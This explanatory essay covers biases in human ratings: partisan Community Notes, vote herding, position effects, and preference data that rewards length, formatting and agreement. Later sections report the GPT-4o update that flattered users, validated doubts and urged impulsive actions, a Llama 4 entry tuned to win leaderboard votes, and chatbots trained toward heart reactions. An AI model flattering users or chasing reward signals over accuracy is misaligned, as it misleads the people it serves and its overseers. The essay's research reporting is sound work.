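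This is a good argument against the idea that Democratic raters approve any criticism of Republicans. It is weaker against a bias in who writes good notes, because an algorithm can't publish notes that nobody wrote. Suppose supporters of each party publish 1,000 misleading posts. Skilled note writers lean left, so the crowd writes sound notes on 630 of the Republican posts and 270 of the Democratic ones. It also writes 5,370 unsound notes on Republican posts and 3,730 on Democratic ones. If raters approve exactly the sound notes, Republican posts receive 60% of the 10,000 proposed notes and 70% of the 900 published ones. These shares match the real data, even though both parties mislead equally often in the example.

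Uneven tolerance among raters could have a similar effect. If Republican raters accepted half of the accurate notes on their own side's posts and Democratic raters accepted only a quarter, X would publish accurate notes on Republican posts at twice the rate of those on Democratic posts. *A potential mechanism for low tolerance feedback loops* (Westermann and Coscia, 2022) simulated ordinary flagging. When users on one side were less tolerant of opposing views, sources on the other side received more flags.

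However, there is little sign that Democrats are less tolerant than Republicans on Community Notes. In Enock and colleagues' first experiment, Republicans were more protective than Democrats, though that experiment concerned abuse, not accuracy. Nudo and colleagues found that the most active tenth of Community Notes raters leaned Republican.

Evidence from outside Community Notes also supports Renault and colleagues. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Mosleh and colleagues found that conservative Twitter users shared more links to low-quality news sites, even when all-Republican panels judged the sites' quality. That finding doesn't depend on who volunteers to write notes. A real difference in what the two sides share is therefore probably a large part of the explanation, but the ratio of 2.3 is a poor estimate of its size because it also reflects which posts attract attention and which ones capable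 volunteers decide to work on.

### Do preference data show the same tilt?

Someone comparing two chatbot answers usually doesn't know which model wrote them, and neither answer belongs to a party. The closest equivalent to a side is the opinion an answer expresses. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested how much that opinion matters with 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts and prepared eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of different AI models, two argued for opposite sides, and one gave a short paragraph to each side. Participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each.

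Opponents on an issue often approved of the same answer. Approval of balanced answers differed by less than 5% between the two sides on average. It was also less than 10% below approval of answers that argued the participant's own case, so people favoured their own side only mildly. On average, liberals approved of the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did, but this was not true of Grok's. The study didn't examine how the models were trained, so it can't show whether human feedback caused the lean.

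Preference data might make this mild favouritism look stronger, because raters have to choose between answers. Suppose 60% of raters support a policy, 40% oppose it, and everyone likes a balanced answer almost as much as one that argues for their side. If raters reliably pick the answer they like slightly more, the answer supporting the policy beats the balanced one by 60 to 40, even though nearly everyone would have been content with the balanced one.

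Before chatbots were common, researchers studying offensive language noticed that annotators' identities affected their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Software trained on such judgements can reproduce them. Feezell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which several automated classifiers were more likely to label posts in Black English as abusive than posts in standard English.

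In the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings, the ranking of models depended on who did the rating. But Stray and colleagues point out that PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts and that the dataset lacks their positions on political issues. It therefore can't show how opposed groups judge the same answer.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers from a common pool. A small model without safety training had written the answers in response to gender-related prompts. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, but political orientation had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity or helpfulness. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white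 participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in average ratings.

Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A developer who recruited the right proportion of each group would still have to deal with most of the disagreement.

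Other kinds of judgement show smaller group differences or none. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements from annotators about which action was preferable in a given scenario. Annotators of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions showing a particular trait at similar rates. Similar averages can hide opposite choices on individual scenarios, and the comparison didn't include political groups. But the finding is a reason not to assume that every demographic difference in a rater pool will affect the results.

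### What pooling does to a minority

Because a reward model puts all raters on one scale, a minority's strong preference can disappear from its scores. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.8, and the other 30% prefer A with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference between the two rewards gives:

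r_A − r_B = ln(0.59 / 0.41) = 0.36

The gap would be 1.39 if fitted to the majority alone and −2.20 if fitted to the minority alone. The minority has the stronger preference, but the reward model learns a mild preference for A that matches neither group's.

Training then favours A for everyone, and the final model can be much more one-sided than the raters were. In the idealised case, training with a penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With a β of 0.1, a common setting, a model that started by giving A and B equally often would end up giving A about 97% of the time. The minority, which rejects A nine times out of ten, would almost always get it. If the developer could tell the groups apart and give each the answer it usually prefers, people would get their preferred answer 83% of the time,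 compared with 59% if everyone gets A.

Taking a majority vote before training makes this worse. If three randomly chosen raters judge each pair, the majority picks A about 63% of the time. With 101 raters, it picks A about 97% of the time, and the minority's preference almost disappears from the data.

Ali and colleagues compared these approaches by training seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using majority votes. Part of the gain may come from having more training examples, since the 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 prompt–response pairs. Keeping every rating also doesn't guarantee that a minority gets what it wants. A still won in the calculation that produced the gap of 0.36, even though that calculation counted every rater's choice.

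The choice of raters also affected the trained models. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings did 5 points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.

### Bias or a difference in values?

The flagging experiments could identify bias because they varied which party was threatened. A rule against violent threats applies whichever party that is, so people who report only threats against their own party are applying it inconsistently. A developer could run the same test on preference data by swapping the political groups in a prompt and its answers, then showing each version to raters from both sides.

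The group differences that Ali and colleagues found are harder to classify. A woman who rates an answer about gender as more toxic than a man does may have noticed an insult that he missed, or she may consider the same insult more serious. Nobody can say which group's average is biased without a standard of toxicity independent of the raters.

Raters may agree on what a carbon tax would cost and still disagree about whether to have one. A developer who averages their preferences and trains on the result in effect takes the majority's side. But if raters mark down an answer for correctly stating that the climate is warming, they have made a factual mistake, and the developer has good reason to override them.

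Someone who rejects an answer about gun control may dislike its conclusion, disbelieve a correct statistic in it, or both, and a single preference doesn't show which. Asking separate questions may not be enough to tell these apart. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether they approved of an answer and whether it was biased, was fair, summarised the issue well and included their own view. The responses to all five questions were strongly correlated.

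## How do earlier votes, position and striking content change what people rate?

Raters also react to things other than an item's content or the side it takes, such as its position on the page and its existing vote count, which they can often see. These cues change the item's salience, meaning how strongly it draws attention, whatever its quality. Visible votes can also cause herding, in which raters follow earlier votes.

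A good comment would keep attracting upvotes even if nobody could see the earlier ones, so a high score isn't evidence of herding. To measure how earlier votes change later ones, researchers have to add votes at random.

### One extra vote

Muchnik et al. reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit one upvote, one downvote or no vote. The next person to view a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next viewer of an untreated comment. This is a relative increase, so if 5% of viewers would normally upvote, the fake vote would raise that to 6.6%. Fake upvotes also raised comments' final scores by 25% on average.

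Fake downvotes attracted both more downvotes and more upvotes, which roughly cancelled out. Sinan Aral, one of the three researchers, explains in MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* that people are more sceptical of other people's negative ratings and more likely to correct them.

Part of the explanation may be higher turnout. Both kinds of fake vote led more people to vote, and users of the site tended to vote up, so the extra votes could offset the more negative voting after a fake downvote. Suppose 10 people normally vote on a comment, eight up and two down, for a score of 6. If 12 people vote after a fake downvote, nine up and three down, the share of upvotes falls from 80% to 75%, but the score from real votes is still 6.

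An unchanged average therefore doesn't show that the downvote had no influence. Downvotes might also do harm on a site where people use them freely. When the study came out, Duncan Watts, a sociologist who studies social influence, similarly questioned whether the positive bias was specific to this site.

The fake votes changed both attention and voting behaviour. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a blog post by another of the researchers, reports little evidence that the fake votes brought in different types of voters. But the proportion of upvotes changed within the same groups of users. Position can't explain this, because the site sorted comments by recency, not score. Some voters may still have gone along with the crowd without changing their private opinion.

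Herding also varied by topic. It appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or stories labelled "fun". So a platform couldn't correct its scores by taking the same percentage off every score.

### When a vote moves the item

On Reddit, an early vote can change both a post's displayed score and where the post appears. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger tested the combined effect on 93,019 posts between September 2013 and January 2014. A program picked the newest post every two minutes, gave it one upvote, one downvote or no vote, and recorded its score four days later.

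Excluding the researchers' own votes, the upvote raised final scores by 11% on average, and the downvote lowered them by 5%. Posts with the extra upvote were also 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Most posts ended with a score of 2 or less, so a few high-scoring posts dominate these averages. The direction of the effects is more certain than their exact size.

Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain mainly to visibility. An upvote moves a post up the page, where more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure views, so they can't rule out that the visible score also changed how people voted.

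Glenski and Weninger ran a parallel experiment on 96,486 comments and found almost the reverse of Muchnik et al.'s result. A fake upvote didn't significantly raise the average final score, while a fake downvote cut it by 37%. By default, Reddit showed only the top 200 comments under a post, and they suggest that in a long discussion, one downvote could push a new comment out of view. They didn't record where the comments appeared, so this explanation is untested. It would explain why the two studies differ, though, because people can correct an unfair downvote only if they see the comment, and on the site that Muchnik et al. used, a downvoted comment stayed where it was.

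### Position without the votes

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, separated the effect of position from the effect of votes. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts, with ten posts in each. They rotated the order so the same post appeared in different positions for different people, and hid the vote and comment counts from some participants. Each participant chose one to three posts to read more about, then rated six posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality.

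Moving a post from the top to positions 6–10 lowered the odds that a participant would choose it by about 40%. The share of people choosing it would fall by less than that, for example from 30% to about 20%. Position had no detectable effect on ratings of relevance, trustworthiness or quality, so in this experiment it changed which posts got attention but apparently not what people thought of them.

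Participants were mostly unaware of the effect. When Chan and colleagues asked how they had chosen, 94% mentioned the content of the posts and only 4.6% mentioned position. People may underestimate the influence of votes too. Priestley and Mesoudi surveyed 489 Reddit users for *Do Online Voting Patterns Reflect Evolved Features of Human Cognition?*, and the users said they gave other people's votes less weight in their own decisions than the researchers had expected. Asking raters whether a score or position swayed them is therefore a poor way to check for bias.

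Showing vote and comment counts made no significant difference in Chan and colleagues' experiment. This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because participants were choosing what to read rather than voting, and every post in the feed was already popular, so the counts did little to distinguish them.

### Eight charts from the same 48 songs

A small effect on each person can become large when every choice changes what the next person sees. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided everyone else among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many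 times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and similar people, yet they produced different hits. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. Downloads were also more concentrated on a few songs in every world than in that group.

Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads instead of in a randomly arranged grid. Quality still mattered, since the songs that did best without visible counts rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

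People had to listen to a song before they could download it, so the download counts could have influenced what they tried, what they liked or both. Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2012 and found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. The hits therefore seem to have come more from differences in attention than in taste.

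Making something look popular can also make it popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts followed the song choices of 12,207 participants and reversed the popularity ranking partway through. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became popular, though the very best songs eventually recovered from being placed at the bottom.

### What happens after a note goes public

A Community Note's visibility jumps sharply when it reaches helpful status, because X then shows it to everyone. Contributors can keep rating the note after that, and it can later lose the status. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared.

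The researchers compared ratings in the four hours before and after X first displayed each note. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% as soon as a note appeared. The jump was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for notes that stayed up.

They then divided raters by how closely their rating history matched the note author's. The table gives the immediate change in upvotes ("helpful" ratings) minus downvotes ("not helpful" ratings) per 15 minutes.

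| Raters' viewpoint compared with the author's | All displayed notes | Notes that stayed up | Notes that later disappeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar | +0.148 | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| Neither similar nor opposed | +0.139 | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| Opposed | −0.032 | −0.011 | −0.083 |

These numbers look small because the average note received only about one rating every 15 minutes. Raters with opposed views supplied 7.9% of the ratings, or about one every three hours, so a drop of 0.03 is substantial for that group. Their votes can also have a disproportionate effect, because the bridging algorithm favors notes approved by people who usually disagree. A note can therefore gain more upvotes than downvotes after it appears and still stop being shown.

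Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ratings that opposed raters gave after the notes appeared. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. The researchers conclude that polarised or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does.

The rerun doesn't settle this. Removing the people most likely to reject a note will usually raise its score, even if they had good reasons to reject it. X also displays a note just after ratings push it over the threshold, sometimes through a lucky run of favourable ratings. Some notes would probably have fallen back below the threshold even if displaying them had changed nobody's behaviour.

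Notes clearly got more attention once they were displayed, but the effect of display on opinion is harder to establish because the people who rated a note after it went public may have differed from those who rated it earlier, even within the same viewpoint group. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. They also found that notes on posts by verified accounts and accounts with more followers were more likely to disappear. Large audiences may bring in more opponents, but prominent people may also post about more divisive subjects.

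### Which posts does anyone judge?

People can only rate a post that somebody has noticed. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to check. Contributors had written notes on 15.6% of them, but those posts had 33.6% of the likes, so a post with a note had on average about 2.7 times as many likes as a post without one. X had displayed notes on only 3.3% of the posts, which had 5.3% of the likes. The researchers counted likes after many notes had gone public, and a visible note may reduce later likes, so the 5.3% figure could understate how popular those posts would have been without visible notes.

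Users can also request a note without writing one, and they do so on even more popular posts. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) compared 558,190 notes with the same number of requests. Posts with requests had an average of 5,284 reposts, compared with 2,646 for posts with notes. They also had more than twice as many views.

This doesn't prove that people prefer to check popular posts. If every viewer is equally likely to request a note, a post with a million viewers will receive far more requests than one with a thousand. Requesting a note takes much less work than writing one, so requests probably follow audience size more closely than notes do.

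A post's emotional tone and how easy it is to check also matter. Requests for notes were somewhat more concentrated on negative posts, while notes more often addressed neutral ones. In *Request a Note* (2025), contributors favoured posts that a GPT model judged more misleading, but they may also have favoured posts that were easier to assess. Before the 2024 US election, according to Poynter (2024), the posts with the most notes in one sample were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and fairly uncontroversial. Another 41 notes were on spam about X turning its like button into a ballot box. Although a large audience helps attract notes, hundreds of checkable claims in X's "Election Integrity Community" had none, including some with millions of views.

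On Reddit, too, people choose posts for reasons unrelated to their importance. Many of Chan and colleagues' participants said they chose a post because it was interesting or funny, and one wrote, "I was curious about the cat". Priestley and Mesoudi's respondents named emotional content and originality among the important reasons for their votes. These are good reasons to read or upvote a post, but they make vote totals a poor measure of accuracy.

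The same problem appeared in the 2026 US midterms, the first nationwide election after Meta replaced its American fact-checking programme with Community Notes. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the vote. An AI model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as concerning US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of those he checked, so the share is approximate.

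Some of these notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. But many gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of fact checks. Mantzarlis could collect only published notes, so it isn't clear whether volunteers overlooked other claims or wrote notes about them that weren't approved.

The number of notes doesn't measure how many important falsehoods have received one. Meta says its American volunteers produce twice as many notes a day as its fact-checkers did. But Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the US bureau of the news agency AFP since April 2025 had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% for X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replies that its programme is newer and needs time.

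A missing note is weak evidence that a post is true. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, studied false claims on X about the midterms and found no note on 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

### Counting flags without counting viewers

A better flagging form, such as one that shows the rules first, might make people rely less on whatever catches their eye. Shim and Jhaver's experiment with 54 forms can't show whether it would, because it measured how fair the process seemed, not how accurate the flags were. The researchers also asked everyone to flag an inappropriate post, so nobody had to spot it in a feed or decide whether it deserved a flag. Some participants wanted to highlight the part of a post that broke the rules, which could at least show reviewers what the flagger had noticed.

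Even if every flag were accurate, the total would still depend on the size of the audience. The expected number of flags is:

F = V × p

The expected number of flags on a post is the number of people who see it multiplied by the probability that a viewer flags it. Suppose that 1 in 100 viewers would flag an abusive post and 1 in 1,000 would flag a merely irritating one. If 100 people see the abusive post and a million see the irritating one, the abusive post will get one flag on average and the irritating one will get 1,000. There is also a 37% chance that nobody flags the abusive post. The same arithmetic applies to upvotes.

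Participants in an experiment usually look at every item. Enock and colleagues' participants flagged about half of the abuse they saw, but on a real platform many people would scroll past it. Some would also see a score or a published note that could change their reaction, so p isn't a pure measure of quality either.

Companies that collect paid comparisons of AI answers can avoid much of this by showing every pair of answers to the same number of raters and hiding how other people voted. Counts of thumbs-down clicks, however, depend on exposure, because a common type of answer will collect more of them than a rare one of the same quality. A developer can at least divide the clicks by the number of times users received each type of answer.

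Platforms can likewise divide flags by views, but this works badly for posts with small audiences, where a lack of flags is only weak evidence that a post is harmless. If 100 people see a post and nobody flags it, the true flagging rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, three times the rate for the abusive post in the example.

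## Which features of a chatbot's answer win votes and thumbs-up clicks?

People paid to compare AI answers can see at a glance that an answer is long, neatly formatted or friendly, but checking whether it is correct takes longer. These noticeable features can therefore distort ratings even when the company hides other raters' votes.

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues had models write in more and less assertive styles, and found that crowdworkers tended to underestimate the factual errors in assertive answers. The same year, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both papers studied models that are now several generations old. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have measured the size of more of these effects and tried harder to separate them from answer quality.

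### Longer answers or fuller ones?

A longer answer often contains more, so people who prefer it may be judging well. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs of deliberately different quality, and the better output was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs that people compared. People chose the better output 66.9% of the time, which could reflect good judgement, a taste for length or both. A wider gap in length didn't make them detectably more likely to choose the better output, which is some evidence against a simple habit of picking the longer one. The researchers also reversed the length difference and asked the same people to judge again, but they warn that rewriting an answer to a word target can change its quality too.

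*PRISM-X* (2026) used regression to estimate the effect of one feature while holding other measured features constant. With each extra 100 characters, the odds that a participant would rank an answer best rose by 15%. At that rate, an answer 300 characters (about 50 words) longer than an otherwise similar one would beat it 60% of the time. Some of this preference may still be for better content, because a regression can adjust only for what the researchers measured.

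Other data show a much weaker effect of length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a preference dataset in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. If the two answers in a pair typically differed by 400 characters, that gap would mean raters chose the longer one only 52% of the time. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on the raters and what they are rating.

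### What training does with a 60% preference

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in reward gives:

r_long − r_short = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

If the reward model learns this as a general fact about length, it will add about 0.41 points to the longer answer on every prompt, which can outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose a short answer would beat a long one 55% of the time if length played no part. Its quality advantage is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20 points, so the longer, worse answer still scores about 0.2 points higher.

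Training then pushes the language model toward answers that earn more of those points. If raters preferred the longer answer in three comparisons out of five, a model that started by giving long and short answers equally often would end up giving the long one about 98% of the time. This figure assumes the idealised training formula and the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier for minority preferences.

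Reward models may also rely on such features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had a machine's polish. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

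On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). Reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. They matched best on lists, which both people and models favored. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the labels in this data as human, although language models helped create some of the datasets in it.

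These results are compatible with *PRISM-X*. One of the lengthened answers in the experiment includes the phrase "muscular fortification through resistance training", so people may have been rejecting clumsy writing rather than length. They can dislike padding and still favour the longer answers that chatbots write naturally. A reward model trained mostly on natural answers may not learn to distinguish them from padded ones.

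Accuracy is harder to see than length or padding. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Overall, the judges rated answers with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When Wu and Aji had accuracy and other qualities scored separately, the language models' evaluations improved considerably, especially on accuracy. The crowdworkers' evaluations didn't improve significantly, probably because the crowdworkers had missed the errors.

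Choosing answers by preference could have serious consequences in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones. Answers with higher preference scores also tended to be rated lower on the qualities most critical to safety, whether the case description was short or long.

### Confidence and agreement

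*PRISM-X* also estimated that, with length held constant, a one-unit rise in an answer's opinionatedness score raised its odds of being ranked best by 7%, enough to win about 52% of comparisons with an otherwise equal answer. Confidence is a different trait, since a chatbot can confidently state a wrong date without expressing an opinion. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues is therefore more direct evidence about confident tone, despite its age.

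Agreement had a larger effect. A one-unit rise in the sycophancy score raised an answer's odds of winning by 18%, equivalent to winning 54% of comparisons. Specificity had a larger effect than either, raising the odds by 33%, so participants were also rewarding something useful. Language models simulating users showed the same preferences for length, sycophancy, specificity and opinionatedness, so replacing human raters with simulated ones would not remove these biases.

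People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. The experiment may understate the appeal of flattery because its raters weren't the ones being flattered. They read replies to somebody else's opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy, whereas participants in *PRISM-X* judged answers in their own conversations.

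People may also like an answer because it takes their view seriously, even if it disagrees with them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) took replies to people who had asked whether they were in the wrong and compared them with versions rewritten to be more receptive. For replies by human commenters, the receptive versions scored 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point quality scale, and 1.51 points higher after adjusting for length. The gain was 1.66 points among replies that judged the asker to be in the wrong.

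Rewriting a chatbot's reply to be more receptive helped much less than rewriting a human's, presumably because chatbots are already quite receptive. Among verdicts against the asker, the preference for taking advice from the receptive version was 0.26 for model-written replies and 1.09 for human-written ones. A developer who penalised every warm or acknowledging phrase to reduce sycophancy could therefore remove something that people value for good reason.

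### Subtracting style from a leaderboard

The operators of Chatbot Arena, who have successively published as LMSYS, LMArena and Arena, introduced a statistical correction for style in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. The ordinary leaderboard fits a Bradley-Terry strength to each model, and the corrected version adds a term for style. With length alone, the formula is:

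P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + g × z)))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, z measures how much longer A's answer is, and g is the effect of length on votes. LMSYS calculates z by dividing the difference in length by the combined length, then rescaling the result. Lengths are in tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020) but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60).

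The regression estimates g and all the strengths together from the votes. If a model wins mostly when its answers are much longer, the length term accounts for part of its success and the model's estimated strength falls. The full version adds similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit advantage in rescaled length would give one of two equally strong models about 56% of the votes, while the same advantage in lists would give it less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which means that much of the apparent preference for lists came from the length of the answers containing them.

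The correction moved some models a long way and left the leader where it was:

| Model | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The corrected ranking measures substance imperfectly. LMSYS acknowledges that the votes are observational and that length may correlate with quality, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step. If a strong model writes longer answers because it explains more, the correction removes credit it earned. Experiments that vary length at random would be more convincing, and LMSYS said it hoped to run some.

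In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and tone, using a Gemini model to classify tone on a five-step scale. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked a chatbot to insult them. The winning tone therefore depends on the request, so a single correction for all prompts can only be approximate.

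According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators stopped applying the style correction to their search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 they began counting comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat, and found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Arena now adds a term for each bias. Scale AI's rival leaderboard corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting, since users may prefer faster answers, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

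### The Llama 4 entry

A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to tune models to please voters. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised the leaderboard score of an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had released a different version to the public, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

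LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving Meta's Llama 4 entry. The entry's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, The Decoder (2025) reported. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, 2025), and it changed its policies. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that LMArena hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry experimental.

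LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below older rivals including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. Style may not explain the whole drop, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. But LMArena's correction for style and tone also lowered the experimental entry's rank, which suggests that style had helped it win votes.

The entry's emojis probably won it few votes, and its long answers probably helped it more. In LMArena's regression, the coefficient for length was 0.238, while the coefficient for emojis was −0.004, practically zero. Commentators focused on the emojis, which were the entry's most conspicuous feature.

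### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

The Llama 4 entry affected a ranking, and later the same month an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, changed how the chatbot treated its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the shift.

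OpenAI didn't blame the clicks alone. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company's early assessment was that each may have played a part once they were combined. For example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a candid one. If one change adds 0.2 points to the flattering answer, the candid one still leads by 0.1. A second change that adds another 0.2 puts the flattering answer ahead, but testing either change alone would have shown no reversal. OpenAI didn't publish its weights or the results of retraining without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

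OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release that bore on the model's behaviour:

- Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
- A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, suggested that people liked it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

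OpenAI sided with the users over its testers and later called this "the wrong call". Its A/B tests measure thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly repeated the signal that the company had just added to training. A model that learns to earn clicks will tend to do well on a test that counts them. The testers' unease was vaguer, but they were looking for something other than what the A/B tests measured.

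OpenAI began the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions for every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence against release is qualitative. OpenAI also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early-testing phase for users and fuller announcements of updates, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs data.

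### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has published the kind of experiment that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart, or "Love", reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages did. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to this reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3), with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested each chatbot on at least a million live prompts.

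The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and scored 4% lower for helpfulness. The aggressive version received 28% more hearts and scored 16% lower. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The answers hardly changed in length, because the researchers had made sure that length had little effect on the reward model's scores, but they became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

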